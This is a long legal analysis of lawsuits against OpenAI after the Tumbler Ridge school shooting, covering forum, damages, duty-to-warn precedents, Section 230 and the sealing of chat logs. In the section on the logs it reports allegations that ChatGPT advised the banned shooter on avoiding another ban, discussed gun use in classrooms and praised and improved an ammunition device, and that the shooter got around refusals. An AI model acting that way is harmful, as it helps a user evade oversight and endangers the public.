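In *Andrews v. Grand & Toy* (1978), a case about a 21-year-old left quadriplegic by a traffic accident, the Supreme Court of Canada capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in all but exceptional cases. It did so partly because it did not want Canadian awards to climb as American ones had. With inflation, the cap is now roughly C$480,000. It does not limit compensation for lost earnings or the cost of care. California has no general cap on damages for pain and suffering outside medical malpractice.

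B.C.'s Family Compensation Act mainly compensates a parent who has lost a child for lost financial support and expenses such as the funeral, and not for grief. Few parents depend on a 12-year-old's income, so they often have little to claim, although a parent might be able to sue separately for their own psychological injury. California law doesn't compensate parents for grief either, but it does compensate them for losing the child's love, companionship and support, which a jury may value in the millions.

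One California rule narrows the gap: when several wrongdoers cause an injury, each has to pay only its own share of the damages for non-financial harm. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a court applied this rule to a bar whose customer was attacked in its car park, so the bar did not have to pay the attacker's share. A jury would probably assign most of the blame for Tumbler Ridge to the shooter. In B.C., a plaintiff who was not at fault can usually collect the whole award from any one wrongdoer.

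Two examples with invented figures show how the rules interact. Suppose a badly injured child needs C$8 million for care and lost earnings, and a California jury values the child's pain and suffering at C$20 million. A bereaved parent has C$20,000 in expenses, and the jury values the lost relationship at C$10 million. Both win on negligence, and neither gets punitive damages.

| What OpenAI would pay (C$) | B.C. law | California law, OpenAI 10% at fault | California law, OpenAI 40% at fault |
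|---|---|---|---|
| Injured child | 8.48 million | 10 million | 16 million |
| Bereaved parent | 20,000 | 1.02 million | 4.02 million |

If the jury put 90% of the blame on the shooter, the injured child would receive only slightly more in California than in B.C., because the cost of care makes up most of the award in both places. The bereaved parent would still receive about fifty times as much in California. The choice of forum therefore matters most to the families of the dead, who would gain little from a ruling that kept the cases in San Francisco but applied B.C.'s damages law.

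The accusation of aiding and abetting could change these sums. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), California's highest court held that a defendant who commits an intentional wrong can't reduce the damages it owes because others were also at fault. If that applied to OpenAI, the injured child in the example could collect the full C$28 million from it. Punitive damages would probably widen the gap further, since Canadian courts award them less readily and usually in much smaller amounts.

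The right to a jury also differs between the two places. *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (Knight, 2026) reports that each of the April lawsuits asks for a jury, and in federal court the plaintiffs have a constitutional right to one on their claims for damages. In B.C., either side can ask for a jury in a case like this, but a judge can refuse if the evidence is too complex. OpenAI has said that B.C. "jurors" are best suited to the case, but a B.C. court might not allow a jury.

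In California, plaintiffs can also question more people before trial. Each side can normally examine ten witnesses under oath for up to seven hours each. In B.C., a plaintiff can usually question only one representative of a company, for seven hours in total, unless the company or a judge agrees to more. This limit is a serious disadvantage for people trying to trace a decision through several departments.

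In B.C., the losing side usually has to pay part of the winner's legal fees, while in the United States each side normally pays its own. Because OpenAI can spend heavily on lawyers, the B.C. rule could deter a family with a weak or uncertain claim, although it would help a family that won.

Most of these differences matter less to the province than to the families. It can't claim for grief or pain, and it can afford to pay a costs order. Its best-supported claim, for medical treatment, rests on a B.C. statute that a B.C. judge would readily apply. By suing in B.C., the province would mainly lose access to OpenAI's witnesses and the chance to work alongside the families in one court.

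### If the judge sends the cases to B.C.

Judges often attach conditions to a dismissal of this kind. They can require the defendant to accept the other court's authority, waive any objection that the claims are now too late, and supply witnesses and documents. They may also let the plaintiffs return if the other court refuses the case. In *Carijano*, the Ninth Circuit criticized the lower court for dismissing the case without such conditions.

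The Bhopal case shows the limits of such conditions. The judge made Union Carbide accept the jurisdiction of India's courts and agree to American rules on handing over evidence, but the appeals court removed the second condition because it applied only to the company. Corley could ask OpenAI to make its reviewers and executives available in B.C., but forcing former employees to go would be much harder.

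If the California court dismissed the case, the plaintiffs could refile in Vancouver, where their Canadian lawyers already work, but such dismissals often end a case. David Robertson, a law professor, surveyed lawyers whose cases American courts had dismissed on this ground, and reported in 1987 that fewer than 4% had reached trial abroad. The survey is old, many lawsuits settle before trial anyway, and B.C. is an easier place to refile than most. Still, some bereaved parents might decide that an award of funeral costs was not worth years in court.

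The rules on appeals slightly favour the plaintiffs, who could appeal a dismissal to the Ninth Circuit immediately. If Corley keeps the cases, OpenAI would usually have to wait until the litigation ends to appeal that decision. Meanwhile, she would move on to whether the company owed anyone a duty.

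## Did OpenAI have a legal duty to warn the police?

No court has decided whether OpenAI had a legal duty to tell anyone about the shooter. In a motion to dismiss filed on 18 November, the company asked Judge Corley to rule that it did not. If she agrees, the claims about OpenAI not calling the police could end before anyone at the company has to testify.

Under current law, OpenAI probably has the better argument on whether it had to call the police. Courts in California and Canada rarely hold one person liable for failing to stop another's violence, and most exceptions involve someone who had real control over the attacker or knew who was in danger. The plaintiffs may do better by arguing that ChatGPT's replies made the shooter more dangerous, because that claim concerns something OpenAI did rather than its failure to warn.

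### The general rule

California law requires people to take ordinary care not to injure others by their own conduct, but it doesn't generally require them to protect a stranger from somebody else. For example, if a bus passenger overhears two people planning a robbery and tells nobody, the victim cannot sue the passenger for it.

Colin Doyle, a professor at LMU Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, applied this rule to Tumbler Ridge. He told CBC News that the legal system generally "disfavors" holding a company responsible for the "independent actions of others", according to LMU Newsroom's *Why the families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims may face difficult issues*.

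The rule has exceptions. A court may find a duty if the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person, as a prison has with its inmates, or with the victim, as a school has with its pupils. A defendant who takes on the job of protecting someone may also have to do it carefully, and one who helped create a danger may have to deal with it.

### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

The plaintiffs' most useful precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his psychologist in 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, decided he was rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned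 Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court allowed their claim against the therapists. The court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. It also held that confidentiality does not excuse a therapist's silence when the public is in danger.

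The court held, however, that the campus police, who had questioned Poddar about the threat and released him, had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with either of them. Knowing about a danger was therefore not enough to create a duty. OpenAI can argue that its reviewers were more like the campus police than the psychologist.

In 1985, California's legislature limited the *Tarasoff* decision by making psychotherapists liable for failing to protect others only if a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 US states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that allow them to, and four that do neither.

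### When nobody knows who the victim will be

*Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) may be the most damaging precedent for the plaintiffs. A California county released a violent teenager from custody on temporary leave to his mother's home. He had said that, if released, he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, the teenager's mother or local parents, because the teenager had not threatened any identifiable child. The court also doubted that general warnings about released offenders would help much.

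The county had far more control over the teenager than OpenAI has over a ChatGPT user, and the county allegedly knew of an explicit threat. If the county had no duty even to tell the police, it is hard to see why OpenAI would have one.

The plaintiffs can answer that calling the police about one user differs from issuing a general warning. The RCMP could have visited the shooter, while parents in Alameda County could only have watched their children more closely. The court in *Thompson* also worried about discouraging the release and rehabilitation of offenders, a concern that doesn't apply to a software company. These distinctions are fair, but Corley would have to read a binding decision narrowly to accept them.

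The California Supreme Court has since been more generous to victims. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, stabbed a classmate in a chemistry lab after staff learned of his delusions about other students. The court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence during class activities. The victim did not have to show that the attacker had threatened her by name. However, the duty came from the university's relationship with the students it was teaching, and OpenAI had no such relationship with the children at the Tumbler Ridge school.

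In another lawsuit against OpenAI, a San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. In her *Complaint* (2026), she asks the court to make OpenAI warn "the individuals its own records identify as targets". She also says she reported the man to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If her allegations are true, OpenAI knew exactly who was in danger, so a win for her would not necessarily help people in Tumbler Ridge.

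### How a California judge decides whether a duty exists

The California Supreme Court set out the current method in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three young athletes had sued the sport's national governing body and the US Olympic Committee over sexual abuse by their coach. A lower court had allowed the claim against the governing body but not the one against the committee, and the Supreme Court agreed that the committee owed the athletes no duty.

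A judge must first decide whether a special relationship, or some other recognized exception, requires the defendant to protect the plaintiff. If none does, the claim fails. Otherwise, the judge considers whether the policy factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) justify limiting or removing the duty. The plaintiffs therefore need to establish an exception before a judge will consider how foreseeable the attack was or how easily OpenAI could have called the police.

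The table applies the main *Rowland* factors to the missing call.

| Factor | For a duty | Against a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Reviewers allegedly saw a credible threat of gun violence | OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning |
| Connection to the deaths | The police could have investigated the shooter | The shooter chose to kill, eight months later |
| Moral blame | Leaders allegedly put the company's image first | OpenAI says its staff made a difficult judgment |
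| Preventing future harm | Companies would have a reason to report threats | Companies might stop looking for them |
| Burden | One call costs very little | A general duty could mean many calls about harmless people |

The burden that a duty to warn would impose could matter most. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that employers owed no duty to stop workers from bringing COVID-19 home to their families. It accepted that the infections were foreseeable but feared that the potential liability would overwhelm businesses and the courts.

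California judges also decide these questions for whole categories of conduct, so much depends on how Corley describes the category. A duty to report every disturbing conversation would look unmanageable, but a duty to report when trained reviewers have concluded that a user poses a credible threat to life would cover far fewer people. At this stage, Corley must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, including that OpenAI's reviewers reached that conclusion, but she does not have to accept the plaintiffs' view that the facts created a duty.

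### OpenAI's motion

According to Bot Mutiny, which relayed a TechCrunch report, OpenAI told the court that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. Bot Mutiny dates the filing to 7 December. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report, says OpenAI filed it several weeks earlier and a less redacted version became public that Monday. The earlier date fits the November date in McIntyre's account, so 7 December was almost certainly when the less redacted version was published.

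The comparison with a therapist helps OpenAI in two ways. ChatGPT is not licensed to treat anyone, and the phrase "readily identifiable person" recalls *Thompson*, where the parents lost because the threat was not directed at an identifiable victim. But California's duty to protect extends well beyond therapists and can apply to universities, for example. OpenAI will also have to show that no other exception applies.

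The plaintiffs could even argue that OpenAI had a broader duty than a therapist would. The 1985 statute protects therapists from liability unless there is a serious threat against an identifiable victim. OpenAI is not a therapist and can't claim this protection, so the broader duty in the *Tarasoff* decision might apply to it. The argument's weakness is that it would expose a software company to more liability than a psychiatrist who had treated the shooter for years.

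OpenAI has made a similar argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's lawsuit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. It will be harder for OpenAI to claim it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its staff had reviewed the shooter's account and considered calling the police. A ruling for OpenAI in Florida also would not bind Corley, who has to apply California or B.C. law.

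### Did OpenAI have a special relationship with the shooter?

To extend *Tarasoff* to OpenAI, the plaintiffs need to show that its relationship with a ChatGPT user resembles a therapist's with a patient. People confide in the chatbot, and OpenAI can read what they write, which may give it knowledge that nobody else has. The company can also close an account or call the police. Fortune (2026) describes the underlying idea as special knowledge of a serious threat combined with the ability to act on it.

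Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks the principle can extend to AI companies. A therapist has to break professional confidentiality to warn someone, but general-purpose chatbots would probably face less strict confidentiality rules, so disclosure is easier to justify. She considers the OpenAI case relatively straightforward because software flagged the conversations and people then reviewed them.

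OpenAI's best reply is that it has far more users than a therapist has patients, and less control over them. A therapist chooses to treat a particular patient, assesses that person and can often seek to have them committed to hospital. OpenAI offers software to hundreds of millions of people, and its staff will never know anything about most of them. In the 2018 university case, the California Supreme Court stressed that special relationships create duties to a limited community, not to the public at large.

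In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar duty for a social networking site. A man had died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl from a dealer he met on the site, and his mother argued that the site should have protected him. The court reasoned that no website could function if it owed a duty of care merely for carrying its users' messages neutrally.

ChatGPT is different because it writes half the conversation, and OpenAI's staff looked at the shooter's. But those facts are a better reason to examine what the chatbot wrote than to treat OpenAI as the shooter's therapist. Lior also points out that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, so a court may hesitate to expect better from content reviewers.

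### Did OpenAI take on a duty by reviewing the account?

A person with no duty to help may still have to act carefully after starting to help. For example, if someone is pulling a drowning swimmer to shore and other rescuers turn back because the swimmer seems safe, the first rescuer can't then let go. The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI took on the job of protecting the public when it set up a system for spotting dangerous users, and then did it badly.

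But starting a review is not enough to create liability. The plaintiffs would generally have to show that OpenAI's carelessness increased the danger, that OpenAI had taken over a duty someone else owed them, or that someone relied on the review. People at the school did not know about the review, and they would have been in the same danger if OpenAI had never looked at the account.

In *Williams v. State of California* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that highway patrol officers who stopped to help an injured passenger did not take on a duty to investigate properly just by stopping. A piece of a passing truck had smashed through a windscreen and injured her, and she said the officers investigated so poorly that she could no longer identify the driver. The officers had not caused her injury, made her situation worse or led her to depend on them.

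The plaintiffs might answer that OpenAI's process stopped its employees from calling the police. If a reviewer would have called but left the decision to management, the company prevented a warning rather than merely failing to give one. Nobody has publicly established that this happened, but evidence from the reviewers could make it one of the plaintiffs' better arguments.

If reviewing conversations creates a duty, a company might also review fewer of them to reduce its liability. Lior recognizes this risk but expects courts not to excuse companies that deliberately avoid looking. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a wrongful-death lawsuit she discusses, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks without anyone restricting it. If only human review counted as knowledge, a company in that position might face less liability than one whose staff had read the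 conversations.

### Did ChatGPT make the shooter more dangerous?

If OpenAI helped create the danger, the plaintiffs would not need to prove a special relationship. OpenAI would owe the ordinary duty to take care in its own conduct, as a driver does.

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, even though the teenagers were the ones driving dangerously. It held that the station had encouraged the race and the risk was foreseeable.

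The families similarly allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to reinforce violent thoughts. Under a traditional principle of American negligence law, someone who realizes that their earlier act has created an unreasonable risk must take reasonable care to stop it from causing harm. If ChatGPT encouraged the shooter, OpenAI might therefore have had a duty to warn the police.

OpenAI can rely on *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which a California appeals court rejected a lawsuit over the suicide of a 19-year-old who had been listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The songs were not aimed at him personally and did not tell him to act at once, whereas the radio station had urged its listeners to hurry to a particular place.

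A chatbot's replies fall somewhere between the two cases. Unlike a record, ChatGPT answers one person directly, but a sympathetic reply about violent feelings is not an instruction to start shooting. OpenAI also disputes the plaintiffs' description of the replies and says ChatGPT repeatedly refused the shooter's requests. The plaintiffs' success with this argument will depend heavily on what ChatGPT wrote.

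### Could ChatGPT be a defective product?

A product defect claim does not require that OpenAI knew about the shooter or that the victims used ChatGPT. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed bystanders to sue over a car whose defective drive shaft had caused a collision.

In a product liability claim, the difficulty is identifying the product and the defect. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after relying on a guidebook. The Ninth Circuit rejected their product liability claim because it concerned the ideas in the book. But the court suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

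Corley could consider ChatGPT's features separately. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the same federal court, did this in 2023 in lawsuits accusing social media companies of addicting children. She allowed some product claims, including ones about weak parental controls and age checks. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could similarly focus on how easily the shooter opened a second account, which has little to do with anyone's ideas.

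The plaintiffs would also have to prove that the defect contributed to the attack. Lior prefers a negligence claim for failing to protect or warn, partly because it avoids the question of whether AI is a product.

### Did OpenAI help the shooter?

The September lawsuits accuse OpenAI of giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). California courts generally also require proof that a defendant knew about the specific wrong it was assisting before they hold it liable for aiding and abetting.

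In *Taamneh*, the case about the Islamic State's use of social media, the US Supreme Court said the complaint about the companies' inaction might have been stronger if a separate duty had required the companies to remove the group. OpenAI can use this reasoning to argue that failing to warn the police counts as assistance only if it already had a duty to warn them.

ChatGPT's replies are a more promising basis for the claim, but timing is a problem for the plaintiffs. Any help ChatGPT gave before the June 2025 review came before OpenAI's reviewers knew about the danger. OpenAI also says that nobody there knew who was using the second account when ChatGPT gave any help through it.

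The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI knew what was happening because its automated systems detected it. A flag from a computer program is unlikely to count as knowledge of a planned crime, however. Aiding and abetting is therefore probably the hardest of their claims to prove, although it could have the largest effect on damages.

### Section 230 and free speech

Even if OpenAI owed a duty, U.S. federal law might protect it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case* reports that OpenAI raised this defense in November 2025 against the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. It is unclear whether OpenAI also invokes it in the Tumbler Ridge motion.

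Section 230 would probably not defeat the claim that OpenAI failed to call the RCMP. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), two men had used a modelling website to find women, whom they drugged and raped. One victim alleged that the site's owner knew about the men and failed to warn its users. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because the company could have given a warning without removing or changing anything its users had posted. The court did not decide whether California law required the warning. OpenAI could likewise have called the RCMP without changing any published content.

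Whether Section 230 covers ChatGPT's replies is a newer question, because OpenAI's model wrote them. OpenAI could argue that the replies draw on users' prompts and other people's writing, but Section 230 does not protect a service for content it helped create. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said it was not meant to cover generative AI. Their opinion does not bind judges, but the law's wording supports it.

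OpenAI relies on the First Amendment in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The best-known ruling on this defence for chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the question. In the Florida State University litigation, a victim's widow argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to escape responsibility for its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

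Free speech is a better defence to the complaint about ChatGPT's replies than to the complaint that OpenAI didn't contact the police. A court would be wary of making a company liable for expressing dangerous ideas, although the radio station in *Weirum* raised a First Amendment defence and lost. A duty to contact the police would force OpenAI to communicate something, but governments already impose such requirements. US law, for example, requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they discover.

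OpenAI could also use that example to argue that it had no duty, since Congress has required reporting for one type of danger but has not created a general duty to report threats of violence.

Courts have allowed some cases against OpenAI to continue without settling these questions. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, who sits on the same court as Corley, refused to dismiss a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. But according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the dispute was about whether the family could pursue two lawsuits at once, so the ruling is weak evidence that a court would find a duty to warn.

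### What if B.C. law applies?

Canadian courts use a different test, though it raises similar problems. The Supreme Court of Canada explained it in *Cooper v. Hobart* (2001). An investor who had lost money through a B.C. mortgage broker argued that the province's regulator should have suspended the broker or warned investors sooner.

The plaintiff has to show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable and that the parties' relationship was close and direct enough to make a duty fair, which Canadian lawyers call proximity. The court then asks whether policy reasons, such as unlimited liability, should rule the duty out. The investor lost because the regulator did not have a close enough relationship with individual investors, even though it allegedly knew about the broker's misconduct.

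It is harder to sue someone for failing to act than for acting harmfully. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), a guest drove home drunk from a private New Year's party and hit another car, leaving a teenager paralysed. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts owed her no duty of care. It described three situations in which people may have to act to protect others: when they invite someone into a danger they created or control, when they supervise a vulnerable person, and when they perform a public function or run a business that carries responsibilities to the public.

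OpenAI fits the last of these best. Canadian courts require bars to take care that drunk customers do not endanger other drivers, partly because bars profit from selling alcohol and can watch how much people drink. OpenAI also profits from its users and monitors some of what they do. However, licensing laws make bars' responsibilities clear, and no comparable law governed chatbots in June 2025.

The facts of *Fullowka v. Pinkerton's of Canada* (2010) are closer to a mass killing, which helps the plaintiffs. During a strike at a Yellowknife gold mine in 1992, a striking miner planted a bomb that killed nine men. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the mine's security company and the territorial government had a duty to take reasonable care to protect the miners, even from an intentional crime. The families still lost because the company and the government had taken reasonable care. OpenAI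 can also point out that the security company was there to protect the mine and that the people who worked in it were a known group.

kylaleelawyer identified the new issue as whether a duty exists when an AI company has recognized "a specific user as a specific threat" but decided not to report it. In Tumbler Ridge the user may have been specific, but the victims probably were not. The plaintiffs' product claim would also be weaker under B.C. law, because Canada's common-law provinces generally require proof that a manufacturer was careless.

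In *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (KevinMD, 2026), Sophie Nunnelley, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, assumed that OpenAI had "followed its legal obligations" and blamed governments for the failure. She is probably right that no statute required OpenAI to warn the police. But judges can recognize a new duty in negligence without a statute, as the court did in *Tarasoff*, so the absence of one does not settle the lawsuits.

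### Could OpenAI have called voluntarily?

OpenAI could have reported the shooter even without a legal duty to do so. Privacy laws in Canada and the United States allow some disclosures in an emergency, although the rules do not fit this case perfectly.

The US Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services can disclose the contents of users' messages. A service may give them to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay, even if it turns out to be wrong about the danger. The act defines government agencies as American ones only, so the safest course would have been to tell the FBI, which could have alerted the RCMP. It is uncertain whether the act covers ChatGPT.

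Canada's federal privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. If the user is alive, the company must promptly tell them in writing. A separate exception lets the company go to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that someone is about to commit. B.C.'s privacy law has its own exception for compelling circumstances affecting health or safety.

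These exceptions might not have covered a vague fear that the user could become violent one day. OpenAI's old threshold of an imminent and credible risk was close to the American emergency test, which may be one reason the company chose it.

Canadian law is less strict about timing than the word "imminent" suggests. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), an accused man in B.C. had told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer that he planned to kidnap and kill sex workers in Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to reveal the danger despite solicitor-client privilege, one of the strongest protections for confidential information in Canadian law. The court held that a threat to an identifiable group could be enough to justify disclosure, and that a serious, clear threat could be urgent even if no date was set.

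If OpenAI's reviewers believed that the shooter posed a credible threat to life, privacy law probably did not prevent the company from warning the police. If they had seen only disturbing fantasies, with no sign that the shooter meant to act, the company would have had weaker legal grounds for reporting them.

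## What did the shooter and ChatGPT say to each other, and who may read it?

Many of the arguments about duty depend on what the shooter and ChatGPT wrote to each other. For seven months after the attack, the public knew almost nothing about those conversations. Since September, the magazine Mother Jones has published excerpts, OpenAI has given the court a count of the chatbot's refusals, and Judge Corley has rejected the company's request to keep the conversations secret. But as of early December, the full logs were still sealed.

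The excerpts suggest that ChatGPT sometimes gave the shooter violent material and encouragement, while OpenAI's figures suggest that it often refused. Both are probably true, but the published evidence does not show how often it did each.

### OpenAI refuses to share the logs

The province had apparently not read the conversations when it sued on 21 September, because OpenAI had refused to share them. "We should all be asking them why," Sharma told reporters, according to Weichel.

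In its brief statement that day, OpenAI gave no reason for the refusal. Companies rarely hand evidence to a likely opponent before a court makes them, so the refusal doesn't prove that OpenAI had something to hide.

The RCMP almost certainly has at least some of the shooter's ChatGPT logs. Staff Sergeant Kris Clark of the RCMP said investigators had used every available legal process to get information from digital platforms, and that every company they asked had complied, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), a Canadian Press story. He did not name OpenAI, but the company had already told the police about the shooter's second account.

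The province obtained the complete chat logs later in the autumn. The province and the school board then attached them to the amended complaint in their lawsuit. It is unclear how they got the logs, but it was most likely through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to give the other relevant documents, often on condition that they stay confidential.

### What Mother Jones reported

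Mark Follman, the national affairs editor of Mother Jones, published the first detailed report on the conversations on 24 September, three days after the province sued. He told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the shooter's history in both ChatGPT accounts and had spoken to several people who knew about the matter (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

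According to Follman's article, OpenAI closed the first account after the shooter asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios with a "famous real-world mall as the target". If that is right, the shooter had named a real place, which makes the request harder to dismiss as fiction. But the mention of a mall would not have led the police to the eventual victims at a school in a town of 2,700 people.

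The more damaging material came from the second account. Follman reported that the shooter told ChatGPT about the ban, and that the chatbot explained it and advised the shooter on avoiding another. He also reported that ChatGPT discussed using a gun in crowded indoor spaces, including classrooms, after declining a related request.

Follman told CTV that the accounts also contained long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, discussions of firearms and explosives, and graphic images the shooter had uploaded. He acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes pushed back or refused, but said the shooter got around the refusals. The last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about the timing of earlier school shootings.

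In a second article in November, Follman reported that ChatGPT had called a homemade ammunition device "super cute" and later suggested improvements to it. IT之家 described this as advice on making a gun, which goes further than the Canadian Press account of the article.

Follman did not identify his sources, who may have shown him the worst passages. OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. But the quotations are probably genuine. OpenAI has since accused the plaintiffs of quoting the logs selectively, but not of inventing anything, and Corley wrote that media coverage had already made many of the conversations public.

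### How politicians reacted

Sharma called the details "shocking" and said that, as a parent, she found them worse than she had imagined. She wrote to the federal government after reading the article to ask for changes to the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). She had announced both the lawsuit and a letter on the same subject a few days earlier, so the article probably strengthened a request she was already making.

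Eby, who was campaigning in a provincial election, said criminal charges should follow if the report was accurate. Sharma said that decision belonged to the RCMP. By December she was no longer attorney general, though the province's lawsuit continued.

Solomon, the federal AI minister, also called the account "horrifying" but would not discuss the details because of the police investigation. His office said he had not known about these particular conversations, so OpenAI evidently did not describe them to him when he met its representatives in February and Altman in March.

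### How the logs came to be under seal

American court files are normally open to the public, and anyone who wants to keep a document secret has to persuade the judge to seal it. The dispute in San Francisco covered the plaintiffs' amended complaints and their briefs against moving the cases to Canada, both of which quoted from the chat logs.

The plaintiffs had filed these documents, but OpenAI had to justify keeping them secret. Under the court's local rules, a party that files material its opponent considers confidential can ask the judge whether to seal it, and the opponent must then justify sealing it.

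Courts require a better explanation for sealing some documents than others. In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), the Ninth Circuit said that sealing documents connected with the merits of a case requires "compelling reasons". Good cause, a weaker standard, applies to documents that have little to do with the merits. In *Kamakana*, a police detective had sued his city, and the federal government objected to the release of documents from the case. The court upheld their release because the government had made general claims about harm instead of specific ones.

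Corley required compelling reasons for sealing the logs. OpenAI might have hoped for the weaker standard because the briefs were about where to hold the case, not who should win, but what ChatGPT wrote is close to the centre of the dispute.

Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, also asked to join the case, but only to unseal records. News organizations often do this because the parties to a lawsuit may agree to secrecy for their own reasons. In this case, the B.C. government also opposed OpenAI on sealing.

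### Why OpenAI's three arguments failed

Corley ruled on 3 December that OpenAI and Altman had not "met their burden" of giving specific reasons that outweighed the public's right of access, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She called their request for "blanket" sealing "particularly inappropriate" because so much had already appeared in the press. Mother Jones had therefore weakened OpenAI's case for keeping the rest secret by publishing the excerpts.

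OpenAI argued that publishing the logs could affect the RCMP's continuing criminal investigation. This can justify secrecy, for example if a document would alert a suspect or influence a witness. The shooter is dead, but the alleged conspirator, James Bryant, faces charges in Washington state. Corley rejected the argument because the RCMP had not asked her to seal anything, and neither had the B.C. government. The police know best what would harm their investigation, so without a request from them, OpenAI had little to support its claim.

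Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which limits when online services can disclose users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny reports that she also found that OpenAI had not shown that it could not itself consent to the disclosure.

The law's treatment of email helps explain the second finding. If Alice sends Bob an email, their email provider generally can't reveal the email's contents, but either Alice or Bob can consent to its release. OpenAI claimed to be in the provider's position. But a person using ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's own software, so OpenAI may be more like Bob, the recipient.

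Corley did not have to decide whether the law covers chatbots in general, because OpenAI had failed to prove its point. If a court later holds that the law does not cover ChatGPT, OpenAI could not use that law to explain why it didn't call the police in June 2025.

Corley called OpenAI's argument about B.C. privacy law a "vague reference". The relevant motions had been pending for more than a month, and no person or institution in B.C. had claimed a privacy interest in the logs. The Canadian Press reported that OpenAI was relying on this law in San Francisco while challenging, in a B.C. court, a document order from the privacy commissioner who enforces it. That was awkward but not contradictory, because the commissioner could have asked for too much even if the law protects the shooter's messages.

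### What the public may see

Corley allowed the parties to redact specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons, as well as references to people outside the case who, according to the plaintiffs, are alive. She identified only one such name in the complaint by the province and the school board.

Corley refused a third request, in which the plaintiffs asked to remove possible sexual content involving a minor. She considered the content too important to the case. According to The Canadian Press, she wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

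That phrase may be one of the most useful in the order for the plaintiffs. Edmonds had alleged that the shooter was 17 in the summer of 2025. Corley's wording suggests that the shooter told ChatGPT that, which would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it had no reason to apply its protections for minors.

The plaintiffs had to file public versions of the amended complaints and their forum briefs on 8 December. Press coverage on 7 and 8 December was about OpenAI's motion to dismiss, not these filings.

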